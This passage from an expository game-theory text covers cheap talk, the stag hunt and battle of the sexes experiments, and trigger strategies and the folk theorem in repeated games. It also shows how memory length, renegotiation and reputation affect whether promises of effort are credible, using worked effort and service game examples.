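Their case against babbling relies on people already sharing a language. A listener starts from the usual meaning of a sentence and then asks, "Why would she want me to think that?" In the original job example, Sally wants the job that suits her, so Rayco should believe her when she says, "I have high ability." Babbling would require Rayco to misunderstand that sentence for no reason. A listener may disbelieve a message because the speaker has a motive to lie, but shouldn't treat plain English as noise.

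Even so, people may not reveal as much as they can. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two jobs needs doing. If Rayco hires her for the right job, Rayco gets 5 and Sally gets 2. If Rayco hires her for the wrong one, Rayco loses 2 and Sally gets 1. If Rayco makes her a manager who chooses for herself, both get 3. In one equilibrium she reveals the right job, but this requires Rayco to interpret everything she could say as naming one job or the other. In English, she can say "I won't tell you." Rayco would then expect only 1.5 from guessing, so Rayco would make her a manager, which is what she wants.

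The argument from shared language is harder to apply when interests only partly match. Suppose the engineer adds a new statement, "the project needs more than 0.63." A minister who believed it would spend about 0.82 instead of 0.65, and only engineers with t above roughly 0.63 would prefer that. So the statement would be true whenever an engineer wanted to make it, and the minister should believe it. But this breaks the two-message equilibrium, and no three-message equilibrium exists. Sobel reports that Farrell's formal version of the argument leaves no equilibrium in the leading examples of this model, and agrees with Rabin that it rules out too much.

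A weaker condition gives a more sensible answer. It requires only that a speaker with the lowest possible t not wish the listener knew t. An engineer with t = 0 wants spending of 0.1. Under babbling, the minister spends 0.5, and the engineer would rather reveal t and get 0. In the two-message equilibrium, the minister spends 0.15 after "low", which the engineer prefers to 0. The condition rules out babbling and keeps the informative equilibrium.

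A shared language may not be necessary either. Crawford's survey describes experiments that scrambled the labels on messages so that subjects could not rely on ordinary meanings. Informative communication usually emerged anyway, though more slowly.

### Two tests for an announced plan

When someone announces a plan, the listener has to judge whether the speaker would carry it out and whether the speaker is telling the truth about it now. Farrell and Rabin propose a test for each. A message is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believed it. It is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

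Suppose Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together. The town has three good restaurants and a poor diner. They get 3 each if they meet at a good restaurant and 1 each if they meet at the diner. If they miss each other, anyone at a good restaurant gets 0 and anyone at the diner gets −2. Farrell and Rabin call this *pure coordination*, because the two want exactly the same thing.

Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." The message is self-committing because if Roberto believes it and goes there, she will want to go there too. It is also self-signaling, since if she were really going to Eatery 1, she would want him there and have no reason to mislead him. Roberto should therefore believe her, and each gets 3. Talking can also get them a higher payoff than following convention. If the station is the obvious place to meet, a pair who don't talk might meet at the diner and get only 1 each.

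In the effort game, Susan's message "I will put in high effort" fails both tests. Slacking is her dominant strategy whether or not Roberto believes her, and she wants him to work hard whatever she plans to do. Even a true message would not change Roberto's choice, because slacking is dominant for him too.

The seller's promise in the service game also fails both tests. Being trusted gives neither an honest seller nor a dishonest one a reason to keep the promise, and both would make it, since even a seller who plans to slack wants to be trusted. Unlike in the effort game, the buyer would act on the promise if it were credible, but it isn't, so p, the probability the buyer assigns to high effort, stays at zero.

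### Aumann's objection and the stag hunt

Some announcements pass the first test but not the second. In the *stag hunt*, two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose what to hunt. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch rabbits alone. Farrell and Rabin use these payoffs, with Artemis's first:

| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
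| **Artemis: rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both players hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting rabbits. The stag equilibrium is better for both, but hunting stag is risky. If Artemis thinks Calliope will hunt stag with probability q, she expects a payoff of 9q from hunting stag and 7 + q from hunting rabbits, so she should hunt stag only if q is above 7/8.

Suppose Artemis says she will hunt stag. The message is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 from joining her and 8 from hunting rabbits. But it is not self-signaling, because even if Artemis planned to hunt rabbits, she would want Calliope to believe the message, since she would then get 8 instead of 7.

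Robert Aumann, in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), argued that such a message is worthless. His argument has four steps:

1. Artemis prefers Calliope to hunt stag, whatever Artemis herself plans to do.
2. If announcing "stag" makes Calliope more likely to hunt stag, Artemis therefore wants to announce it whatever she plans.
3. Calliope knows this, so hearing "stag" tells her what Artemis wants her to do, which she already knew, and nothing about what Artemis will do.
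4. A message that tells Calliope nothing new should not change her choice.

The first two steps follow from the payoffs. The third is open to question because it assumes Artemis has settled her plan before she speaks. If she decides afterwards and thinks Calliope has probably believed her, hunting stag is her best choice. She would plan to hunt rabbits only if she expected Calliope to doubt her. Either response from Calliope would prove correct if Artemis expected it, so logic alone doesn't settle whether the announcement works. Farrell had made a similar point in 1988, when he called Aumann's criticism compelling if players chose their move before their message, but said matters were "rather unclear" if they chose the message first. He and Rabin later wrote that they saw the force of the argument but suspected talk would do "a good deal" to bring about the stag hunt.

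Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this in Barcelona with 252 participants, mostly undergraduates. They played ten rounds and were randomly re-paired each round. In the main condition, one member of each pair marked a choice on a slip of paper that read "I intend to play", and then both chose their actions. Charness used three stag hunts that differed in how risky it was to hunt stag, including the one above with payoffs multiplied by ten. In a second condition, the sender chose an action before sending the message, and in a third, nobody sent messages. A fourth condition used a prisoner's dilemma to check whether people felt bound by what they had written.

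| Condition | Senders who announced the cooperative action | Of these, senders who took it | Pairs in which both took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, message first | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, action first | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | – | 16% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with messages | 79% | 10% | 2% |

When the message came first, the result was close to what Farrell and Rabin had expected. Receivers rightly believed the announcements, as senders had expected them to. The rate hardly varied with the risk, and was also 86 per cent in the game with Aumann's payoffs. The written slip alone did not produce this, because people made much the same announcement in the prisoner's dilemma, but only 7 of the 71 who promised to cooperate did so.

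The order of choices also mattered, although the receiver couldn't see the sender's action in either case and the payoffs were similar. Charness suggests that choosing the action first may make people notice that the message serves the sender's interests. This evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because the action-first condition had only six groups of six. Two of them settled almost entirely on stag and two almost entirely on rabbits. When Charness treated each group as a single observation, he could distinguish the results from those with the message first, but not from those with no messages.

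The results of an experiment in Manchester were much closer to Aumann's view. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had both players announce their intentions by computer and compared two stag hunts. In both games, hunting stag paid 1,000 if the other player did the same and nothing otherwise. In the first, hunting rabbits paid 800 whatever the other player did, so a player who planned to hunt rabbits had no reason to mislead the other. In the second, hunting rabbits paid 900 if the other player hunted stag and 700 if not, which gave such a player the motive to mislead that Aumann described.

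Players announced "stag" about equally often in the two games. When both had announced it, both hunted stag in 137 of 148 cases in the first game, but in only 32 of 130 in the second. Talk raised the overall rate of successful stag hunts from 2 to 70 per cent in the first game, but only from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent in the second.

Charness then ran the second game with one-way written messages, and both players hunted stag 84 per cent of the time. The payoffs therefore can't explain the gap between Barcelona and Manchester. Two-way messages might explain it, although in an earlier stag hunt covered by Crawford's survey they worked better than one-way messages, succeeding 90 per cent of the time compared with 53 per cent. The use of paper or differences between the students may also have played a part, and Charness reaches no firm conclusion. The experiments refute the claim that a self-serving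 announcement must be worthless, but they don't show that it will reliably work.

Even fully credible talk does not always lead to the better equilibrium. Clark and colleagues also tried a game in which players who planned to hunt rabbits wanted the other player to hunt rabbits too, so the message "stag" passed both tests. Fewer than half of the announcements were "stag", and most pairs ended up hunting rabbits. The safe outcome was worth 900, compared with 1,000 for the stag, and many players seem to have used their messages to secure it.

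### When each side prefers a different agreement

In the *battle of the sexes*, unlike in the stag hunt, the players disagree about which equilibrium is best. Pat and Chris want to spend the evening together, but Pat prefers the opera and Chris prefers a boxing match. If both go to the opera, Pat gets 2 and Chris gets 1. If both go to the match, these payoffs are reversed, and if they go to different places, both get nothing.

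If only Pat can speak, "I'm going to the opera" passes both tests, and Chris should go along with it. But if both speak at once, each may announce their own favourite, and the messages won't settle where to go. Farrell's 1987 model shows how much talk can achieve in this situation. He applied it to firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. The players announce their plans simultaneously. If the plans match, the players carry them out. Otherwise, they try again until the rounds of talk run out. Neither player has a special role, so Farrell assumes that both use the same strategy.

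Without talk, each player goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. They meet 44 per cent of the time and average 0.67 each. With one round of talk, each announces their own favourite with probability 0.8. The announcements match 32 per cent of the time, and the players then go to the place they both named. Otherwise they choose as they would have without talking. This raises the chance of meeting to 62 per cent and the average payoff to 0.93. More rounds help, but they also make each player more willing to hold out for their own favourite. The average payoff never rises above 1, however many rounds there are, and a player would get 1 by giving in. The players would average 1.5 each if they both obeyed a coin toss.

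The loss depends on how much they disagree. If the favourite outing were worth 1.1 instead of 2, they would choose the same outing about 95 per cent of the time with unlimited talk. But Farrell found that any conflict prevents complete coordination.

The experiments in Crawford's survey fit this pattern. Pairs coordinated 41 per cent of the time without talk, 55 per cent with one round of two-way talk and 63 per cent with several rounds. They coordinated 95 per cent of the time when only one player could speak, almost always on the outcome that player preferred. Letting both players speak made the outcome less one-sided, but they failed to coordinate far more often.

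### What talk cannot change

Announcing a plan changes what the players expect of each other, which can decide the equilibrium they reach when the best action depends on those expectations, as in the dinner example, the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes. A dominated action is worse than some alternative whatever the player expects, so in a single play no announcement can make it worth taking. High effort is dominated for both partners in the effort game and for the seller in the service game. Each of these two games also has only one equilibrium, so talk can't affect which one the players reach. Some people keep promises of high effort anyway, but with the payoffs in the tables, the seller will do careful work only if slacking carries a penalty that the single sale doesn't include.

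## How repeated play enforces a promise, and whose memory it needs

Repetition can supply such a penalty. A seller who slacks now may lose the buyer's future business. That loss can outweigh the half point gained, provided another sale is likely enough and somebody remembers what happened.

### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose Susan and Roberto play the effort game repeatedly with continuation probability δ, and both remember every round. Susan says, "I'll work hard as long as we both do, but if either of us slacks, I'll slack from then on." Roberto says the same. Each is promising to follow a *trigger strategy*, in which a player cooperates until someone defects and then stops cooperating.

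If both stick to it, each gets 7 per round. If Susan slacks, she gets 8 in that round and 6 in every later one, which averages 8(1 − δ) + 6δ = 8 − 2δ. She does at least as well by keeping her promise if 7 ≥ 8 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. The threshold is 1/2 because she gains one point now by slacking and loses one in every later round, and at δ = 1/2 she can expect one later round on average.

The threat is also credible, because once each partner expects the other to slack, slacking is the best response in every round. The strategies are therefore subgame perfect.

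In the service game, suppose the same buyer returns each round. The buyer trusts and the seller works hard until one of them fails to do so, and from then on the buyer refuses and the seller slacks. The seller gets 1 per round by keeping the promise, or 1.5 once and then 0 by breaking it, which averages 1.5(1 − δ). Keeping the promise is at least as good if δ is at least 1/3. The threshold is lower than in the effort game because the seller gains only half a point by slacking and loses a full point in each later round.

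Neither threshold can be lowered with harsher punishments, because the trigger strategies already impose the harshest ones possible. Susan can always get at least 6 by slacking, and the seller can always get at least 0.

With δ above the threshold, the promise is self-committing, but it is still not self-signaling. Suppose δ is 0.75 and each partner in the effort game either follows the trigger strategy or slacks in every round. Their average payoffs are:

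| | Roberto: trigger | Roberto: always slack |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: trigger** | 7, 7 | 5.75, 6.5 |
| **Susan: always slack** | 6.5, 5.75 | 6, 6 |

This is a stag hunt. Susan should follow the trigger strategy if she thinks the probability that Roberto will follow it is above (1 − δ)/δ, which is 1/3 here. But even if she planned to slack throughout, she would want him to believe her promise, because she would get 6.5 instead of 6. Aumann's objection and the mixed experimental evidence about it therefore apply to promises in a repeated game.

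### The folk theorem

Repetition can support many other arrangements. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves the general result, called the *folk theorem*, for subgame-perfect equilibria. If the commitment folk theorem allows a pair of payoffs, and the pair gives each player strictly more than their minimum, then some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game has those average payoffs when δ is close enough to 1.

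The theorem assumes that players see all past actions, that there is no known last round, and that players can base their choices on a public random draw. Without the draw, they can still come as close as they like to the same payoffs. With three or more players, the theorem requires a further condition, because the players who carry out a punishment may need a reward that the offender doesn't share. In an example from Fudenberg and Maskin, three players always receive identical payoffs, so nobody can be punished alone, and some outcomes that the theorem would otherwise allow are impossible however patient the players are.

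In the effort game, each player must get more than 6. In one possible arrangement, Roberto always works hard and Susan slacks in 40 per cent of rounds, which gives Susan 7.4 and Roberto 6.2. The threat of returning to the one-shot equilibrium forever is enough to sustain this arrangement. James Friedman had already shown that this threat works for any payoffs that are better for both players than those of a one-shot equilibrium.

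Other games need harsher punishments, which may also hurt the punisher. In Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for two players, each player holds the other to the minimum for a fixed number of rounds, then both return to the original arrangement. If either player departs from the punishment, it starts again.

Limited punishments can work in the effort game too. Suppose a breach leads to T rounds of mutual slacking before the partners start afresh. The offender gains one point now and loses one in each of those rounds, so the punishment deters a breach if δ + δ² + … + δᵀ is at least 1. One round is never enough, because δ is below 1, but two rounds are enough if δ is at least 0.62.

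Slacking in every round, whatever has happened, is also an equilibrium at every δ. Repetition can therefore make a promise worth keeping, but only if the players expect cooperation. Economists often assume that players will settle on one of the better equilibria. Farrell and Maskin (1989) observe in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* that this seems to presuppose that the players negotiate before play. Talk serves the same purpose here as in the stag hunt.

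### Who has to remember

So far both players have remembered the past. Now suppose one of them has no *persistent memory*, meaning it carries no information from one encounter to the next. That player still knows the payoffs and can reason about what the other will do.

If Roberto forgets, his effort can't depend on what Susan did earlier. Slacking never loses her points in later rounds, so she slacks in every round. Roberto can work this out without remembering anything, so he slacks too. Susan could use her memory to reward his effort, but each reward would lose her a point and could not influence him afterwards. The same argument applies if Susan forgets and Roberto remembers.

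The service game is different because only the seller is tempted. If the buyer forgets, the seller can slack without losing future trust, so the buyer refuses. If only the seller forgets, the buyer can trust until the first breach and refuse afterwards. A seller who works hard every time gets 1, while one who slacks every time gets 1.5(1 − δ), so hard work is again the better policy if δ is at least 1/3. The seller needs to know only that the buyer will remember.

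| Who remembers | Effort game | Service game |
|---|---|---|
| Both | High effort possible if δ ≥ 1/2 | Trust possible if δ ≥ 1/3 |
| Only the promiser (Susan or the seller) | Both slack | Buyer refuses |
| Only the listener (Roberto or the buyer) | Both slack | Trust possible if δ ≥ 1/3 and refusing after a breach is worthwhile |
| Neither | Both slack | Buyer refuses |

The condition in the third row matters because a forgetful seller who has slacked once will work as hard as ever in the next round. If the buyer knows this, trusting again is better than refusing, so the threat to refuse is not credible. For the threat to be credible, a breach must lower p, the probability of high effort, to one half or less. The exception is a borderline case in which the seller works hard with probability one half in every round and the buyer is indifferent.

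This can happen if the seller behaves worse after a breach. A seller who remembers can easily do so, because slacking is the better choice once the buyer refuses.

The other way is that the breach reveals the seller's type. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the seller is a *commitment type* that always slacks, and that all other sellers always work hard. The buyer trusts at first, because p is 0.95. A single sloppy job then shows that the seller is the commitment type, so p falls to zero and refusing is the best response. An ordinary seller works hard to avoid being taken for the commitment type, and needs no memory to do so.

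Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, show that a punishment may require the offender's help. In their example, one lasting player meets a new partner each round, who knows the past but cares only about the present. The partner has an action that holds the lasting player's payoff to 0 at most, but will choose it only if the lasting player takes a self-damaging action at least half the time, which lowers the lasting player's payoff to −0.5 or less. The lasting player will go along with the punishment if it ends after a set number of rounds and restarts whenever they resist.

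The order of moves also matters. Suppose Susan plays each round of the effort game with a new partner who knows how she has behaved. If the two choose simultaneously, each partner slacks because they won't play with her again, so Susan slacks too. If the partner moves first and Susan then matches what they did, the partner gets 7 for working hard and 6 for slacking. This gives the partner a reason to work hard, and the prospect of later partners gives Susan a reason to match them if δ is at least 1/2.

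### How much memory is enough

An agent's *memory length*, K, is the number of past rounds it can see when it chooses. A trigger strategy punishes a breach forever, yet it needs only K = 1. For example, Susan works hard if both partners worked hard in the last round, and otherwise she slacks. After a breach, both slack in every later round, because the last round they can see always includes slacking.

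More elaborate arrangements may need more memory. Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian (2009), in *Repeated games with one-memory*, proved a folk theorem for K = 1 in games with rich sets of actions, such as a continuous range of prices. Players could use small changes in price to signal how far a punishment has progressed, which they can't do when they choose only between high and low effort. Their later *Bounded memory Folk Theorem* (2016) shows that patient players can approximate the folk theorem's payoffs with finite memory in a wider range of games.

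The trigger strategy does worse when players make mistakes. Suppose one in a hundred attempts at high effort turns out as low effort, and the partner can't tell that it was an accident. The threshold for δ rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, but the first accident, expected after about 50 rounds, ends cooperation for good. At δ = 0.9, the average payoff is 6.84. At δ = 0.99, when the game lasts 100 rounds on average, it is only 6.33, because most of the rounds come after the breakdown.

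A more forgiving strategy can recover from an accident. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) describes several strategies that look back only one round. *Tit-for-tat* copies the partner's last action. If two players use it, one accident makes them take turns slacking, and each averages 6.5 until another accident occurs. A player using *generous tit-for-tat* sometimes works hard even after the partner has slacked. At the effort game's payoffs, the probability of doing so is one half.

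A player using *win-stay, lose-shift* works hard if both partners did the same thing in the last round and slacks otherwise. After an accident, both partners slack for one round and then resume high effort. But one round of punishment doesn't deter deliberate slacking in the effort game, as the calculation above showed. Two rounds can, but a player must remember more than the last round to slack for exactly two.

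### Remembering more than the other player

A longer memory does not improve a player's long-run average score against an opponent whose fixed strategy depends only on the last round. Press and Dyson (2012) proved this in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. They showed that for any strategy the player with the longer memory uses, there is a strategy that remembers only the last round and gives both players the same long-run average scores.

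The proof replaces Susan's strategy with its average:

1. There are four possible outcomes of the last round. For each outcome s, let q(s) be the proportion of times that Susan works hard after s, averaged over everything older that she takes into account.
2. Roberto sees only s, so once s is given, his choice is independent of the older events that influence hers. If he works hard with probability r(s), both work hard after s in a proportion q(s)r(s) of cases, and the same multiplication gives the other three outcomes.
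3. Now let Susan forget the older events and simply work hard with probability q(s) after s. Each outcome leads to the next with the same frequencies as before, so the long-run mix of outcomes is the same, and so are the scores.

For example, suppose Roberto plays tit-for-tat and Susan counts rounds so that she can slack in every fourth one. In each four-round cycle she gets 5, 7, 7 and 8, which averages 6.75. She always works hard after a round in which only one of them did, and half the time after a round in which both did. If she stops counting and instead tosses a coin to decide whether to slack after each round in which both worked hard, she still averages 6.75. She would average 7 if she never slacked.

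The same reasoning applies to a partner who remembers nothing. With such a partner, Susan's strategy is equivalent to working hard with one fixed probability, which is why her memory was useless when Roberto forgot.

Later work strengthened the lemma. According to Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025), any strategy with memory length n has a best response with the same memory length. They credit *Should I Remember More Than You?*, by Levínský, Neyman and Zelený, with extending this result to more general games, including those with discounted payoffs, and with showing that the best response need not randomise. Sometimes a best response needs even less memory than the opponent's strategy.

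A short memory can also let one player exploit another. Press and Dyson found strategies with K = 1 that force a fixed relation between the two players' scores. In the effort game, Susan could work hard with probability 5/7 whenever Roberto has just worked hard, and never otherwise. Her average payoff then exceeds 6 by three times as much as his does. Roberto's best response is to work hard in every round, which gives him about 6.43 and her 7.29. But Susan has to stick to the rule even though she would get 8 by slacking against a partner who always works hard. If Roberto thinks she might give in, he can refuse to work hard until she offers better terms.

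The lemma assumes that Roberto's strategy is fixed, and it covers only one opponent at a time. In *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) looked for the best single strategy against two opponents, each with K = 1. In 152 trials with random pairs of opponents, a strategy that also took the opponent's first two moves into account never did worse than the best K = 1 strategy and often did better. The opening moves probably help distinguish the two opponents.

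The lemma also requires the same game to be repeated indefinitely, and it compares long-run averages. If everyone knows that the game has ten rounds, a player facing a trigger strategy would want to slack only in the tenth, and to do that it has to count the rounds.

The lemma also does not determine which strategies players will arrive at. Stewart and Plotkin (2016), in *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, accept Press and Dyson's result but find that longer memories help cooperation evolve by providing more ways to stabilise it. In their simulations, longer memories often evolved even when players were penalised for having them.

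Schmid and colleagues found a case in which remembering more was a disadvantage. They simulated pairs of players who learned by trial and error. At each step, one player considered a random new strategy, and the more it improved that player's score, the more likely the player was to adopt it. Some players could use any strategy with K = 1, while "reactive" players could respond only to the other player's last action, not their own. The table shows the row player's average payoff at the effort game's cost-to-benefit ratio, converted to the effort game's scale.

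| | Other player: full K = 1 | Other player: reactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Full K = 1** | 6.27 | 6.18 |
| **Reactive** | 6.28 | 6.23 |

A player did better by being reactive, whatever the other player could remember, but two players with the fuller memory did better than two reactive ones, so the choice of memory was itself a prisoner's dilemma. All these payoffs are far below the 7 that full cooperation would give, so these learners rarely established lasting cooperation.

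The disadvantage of players with more memory came from the random search for strategies rather than from memory itself. A full strategy has four probabilities and a reactive one has only two, so a random search is more likely to find extreme behaviour, such as almost never cooperating, among reactive strategies. Schmid and colleagues tested this explanation by drawing four random numbers for every player and averaging them to build the simpler strategies. The players with more memory then won. Their disadvantage also shrank or disappeared when players gave up little by cooperating and rarely adopted a worse strategy.

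### A known last round

All this depends on the players never being sure that a round is the last. If Susan and Roberto know there will be exactly 100 rounds, both slack in round 100, because nothing follows it. Since they will slack in round 100 whatever they do in round 99, they slack in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they slack from the start. The seller's promise fails for the same reason.

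This *backward induction* requires the stage game to have only one equilibrium. If it has several, players may be able to reward good conduct by playing a better equilibrium at the end. Backward induction also requires common knowledge of the number of rounds. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from this common knowledge makes cooperation possible.

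Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, instead introduced a small doubt about one player. Suppose Roberto thinks there is a probability θ that Susan can only play tit-for-tat. With n rounds left, he can work hard until she first slacks, and slack from then on. Compared with mutual slacking, this earns him n more points if she does play tit-for-tat and loses him at most one point if she doesn't. His expected gain is therefore at least θn − 1, which is positive if enough rounds remain.

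An ordinary Susan, who is free to slack, now has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat. If she slacks first, she gains at most two points over mutual slacking, but she reveals that she is free to slack, and both players slack from then on. Imitating tit-for-tat keeps her total within three points of Roberto's, so she shares in the gains from cooperation and does better than by slacking first when many rounds are left.

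Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any slacking has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. With the effort game's payoffs, in equilibria that can't be improved for both players, neither player slacks while more than 3 + 8/θ rounds remain. If θ is 0.1, the limit is 83 rounds, so both work hard for at least the first 917 rounds of a 1,000-round game. Slacking can be much rarer than the limit allows. At θ = 1 the limit is 11 rounds, but Roberto would slack only in the last round.

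Cooperation can survive even if Roberto knows that Susan is free to slack, as long as she isn't sure that he knows. She then keeps pretending that she has to work, and he goes along with it because he gains too.

The model's weak point is its choice of tit-for-tat. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that in a long enough two-player game, any chance, however small, of facing a suitable kind of "crazy" player can support almost any payoffs that the folk theorem allows. Doubt about the other player therefore explains cooperation only if there is a reason to expect tit-for-tat in particular. Kreps and colleagues point out that tit-for-tat is simple and natural, and that it won Robert Axelrod's tournament for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Andreoni and Miller tested the model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour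 well.

### Talking again after a breach

Talk can help players agree on a trigger strategy, but it can also undermine one. Suppose Roberto slacks, and the plan now requires both to slack forever, which gives each of them 6. He says, "Let's forget it and start again." Each would get 7 if they did, so Susan is tempted to agree. But if Roberto expects her to agree, he loses nothing by slacking, and his original promise is no longer credible.

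Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it never leads the players into a situation that is worse for both than another situation in the same equilibrium. The trigger strategy fails this test because mutual slacking is worse for both than mutual high effort. One can object that Susan has just seen a promise broken and may not believe a new one. Farrell and Maskin reply that if the players think cooperation is sustainable, one breach shouldn't persuade them to give it up.

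In the effort game, a different punishment passes the test. If Roberto slacks, his penance is to work hard for one round while Susan slacks, and then both return to high effort. He gains one point by slacking and loses two in the next round, so the punishment deters him if δ is at least 1/2. If he skips the penance, he gains one point but still has to do it a round later, so skipping isn't worthwhile at that δ either. Susan gets 8 during the penance, so she doesn't want to waive it. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrects a step in Farrell and Maskin's general proof, using slightly stricter conditions, but this example doesn't depend on that proof because its numbers can be checked directly.

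This punishment requires more memory than the trigger strategy. If Susan slacked and Roberto worked hard in the last round, she may have broken her promise, or he may have been making up for breaking his earlier. To tell which, the partners have to look further back or keep a note of who owes whom.

The service game has no such penance. To deter the seller, a punishment must leave the seller with less than 1 per round. The buyer can get 1 per round only by trusting a hard-working seller every time, which would also give the seller 1. Any effective punishment therefore leaves both below 1, and both would gain by calling it off. So a promise of careful work in every sale can't be weakly renegotiation-proof, however likely the next sale is. A refund could change this, because a buyer who can claim compensation has a reason to insist on it.

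## What a reputation can replace, and how long a record it needs

A buyer who returns every round can punish a seller for breaking a promise to them. Many sellers instead meet a new buyer each time. Only later buyers can punish those sellers for a broken promise, and they have to learn about it from a record, such as a page of reviews.

If every new buyer can read the whole record, a trigger strategy still works when δ is at least 1/3, but there is also an equilibrium in which the seller slacks and the buyers refuse in every round. Reputation theory shows that a small doubt about the seller can rule out this bad outcome.

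### At most six refusals

Suppose buyers think there is a 1 per cent chance that the seller is a commitment type that always works hard. Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* that a patient player facing a sequence of one-time opponents then gets at least nearly the commitment payoff in every Nash equilibrium. The same holds for any chance above zero. The seller only needs to be able to behave as the commitment type would, without binding themselves to anything.

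Suppose an ordinary seller works hard every time. A buyer refuses only if they think the probability of high effort is one half or less. When the seller works hard anyway, the next buyer applies Bayes' rule, dividing the old probability of the commitment type by the probability that the refusing buyer gave to high effort. Each refusal therefore at least doubles the probability of the commitment type, which never falls while the seller keeps working hard.

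Successive refusals therefore raise the probability of the commitment type from 1 per cent to at least 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 per cent. After the sixth, the commitment type alone makes high effort more likely than not, so buyers trust from then on. *Reputation* (Manea 2016) gives the general limit on refusals as ln μ / ln π, where μ is the initial probability of the commitment type and π is the belief below which buyers refuse. Here the limit is 6.64, so buyers can refuse at most six times. If the initial probability were one in a million, they could refuse at most 19 times.

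In the worst case, all six refusals come at the start. The seller gets −0.8 in each of those rounds and 1 in every later one. The average is 1.8δ⁶ − 0.8, which is 0.16 at δ = 0.9, 0.89 at δ = 0.99 and 0.99 at δ = 0.999. A seller's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well as this simple one. So once δ is above about 0.87, there is no equilibrium in which buyers always refuse and the seller gets 0.

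Buyers can trust a seller without being convinced that the seller is the commitment type, because they may expect ordinary sellers to work carefully too. In that case, they learn nothing about the seller's type from careful work. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, gives an equilibrium of this kind in which the probability buyers assign to the commitment type stops rising after one round.

The effect of a reputation depends on which types of seller buyers consider possible. Mailath notes that if the only alternative to an ordinary seller is one who always slacks, buyers' doubt about the seller's type has no significant effect on the set of equilibria. If buyers allow for a type that works hard with probability slightly above one half, a patient seller can secure almost 1.25, the payoff from committing to work hard with that probability, because a long record can reveal it.

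### What the full record does not guarantee

Levine and Fudenberg assume that each buyer observes all previous play and that the two sides choose simultaneously. They warn that without simultaneous moves, different strategies may look the same to observers and the result has to change. If refusing meant buying nothing, a refused seller could not show any effort. The next buyer would still put the chance of the commitment type at 1 per cent, and the refusals might never end. In the service game, a buyer who refuses still buys the basic version, so later buyers can see how well the seller served that buyer.

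The result also guarantees a payoff only for the seller. Pei cites a formula, from earlier work with Li, for how often a patient seller might work hard when buyers see the full record. With the service game's payoffs, this can be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of rounds. At the lower end, buyers trust in 80 per cent of rounds and the seller works hard in half of those. The seller averages 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, as the theorem requires, but buyers average only 0.2.

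### Buyers who see only the last few rounds

Few real buyers see a seller's whole history. Pei mentions that eBay showed the number of positive and negative ratings from the last six months, but not their exact timing. In Pei's model, each buyer likewise sees only how many times each action appears among the seller's last K actions, and doesn't know how long the seller has been in business. The argument about six refusals no longer applies, because a buyer can't see everything that earlier buyers saw. A patient seller can still secure nearly the commitment payoff in every equilibrium, even if K is 1.

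Pei's proof depends on a "no-back-loop" property: it is never optimal for the seller to slack with a clean record and later make the record clean again. With K = 1, one can check this directly:

1. Suppose the seller slacks after a careful round and works hard after a sloppy one. The next buyer sees only the current action, so working hard brings the same future benefit in both cases.
2. The seller's choices then make sense only if effort costs at least as much now after a careful round as after a sloppy one.
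3. Effort costs 0.5 if the buyer trusts and 0.8 if not. Buyers must therefore be no more likely to trust after a careful round than after a sloppy one.
4. But in that case working hard brings no future benefit, and the seller would not have done it after the sloppy round.

With longer records, a seller who planned such a cycle could always do better in one of two ways. They could slack just before the record became clean, which would start the next cycle sooner. Or they could slack again each time the old sloppy job was about to drop out of view, so the record always showed exactly one. Buyers see only the counts, so they would treat all these records alike.

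An ordinary seller with a clean record therefore slacks in at most one round of the whole game. A buyer who doesn't know which round it is has little reason to think the seller will slack in this one. If the chance that the seller is the commitment type is 1 per cent, the probability that a seller with a clean record will slack is at most 99(1 − δ), which is just under 10 per cent at δ = 0.999. Trusting is then the best response, and a seller who always works hard faces at most K refusals, all before the record is full.

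Pei's guarantee requires a more patient seller than the full record does. The limit of 99(1 − δ) falls below one half only when δ is above about 0.995, which corresponds to a game that lasts more than about 200 rounds on average. With a full record, the seller can count on 0.89 at δ = 0.99.

### Why a longer record can be worse for buyers

Buyers can count on high effort in nearly every round only if K is below a cutoff. If buyers trust only when the probability of high effort is at least x, the cutoff is 1/(1 − x), rounded up. In the service game x is one half, so the cutoff is 2 and K must be 1. If x were 90 per cent, the cutoff would be 10 and K could be as high as 9.

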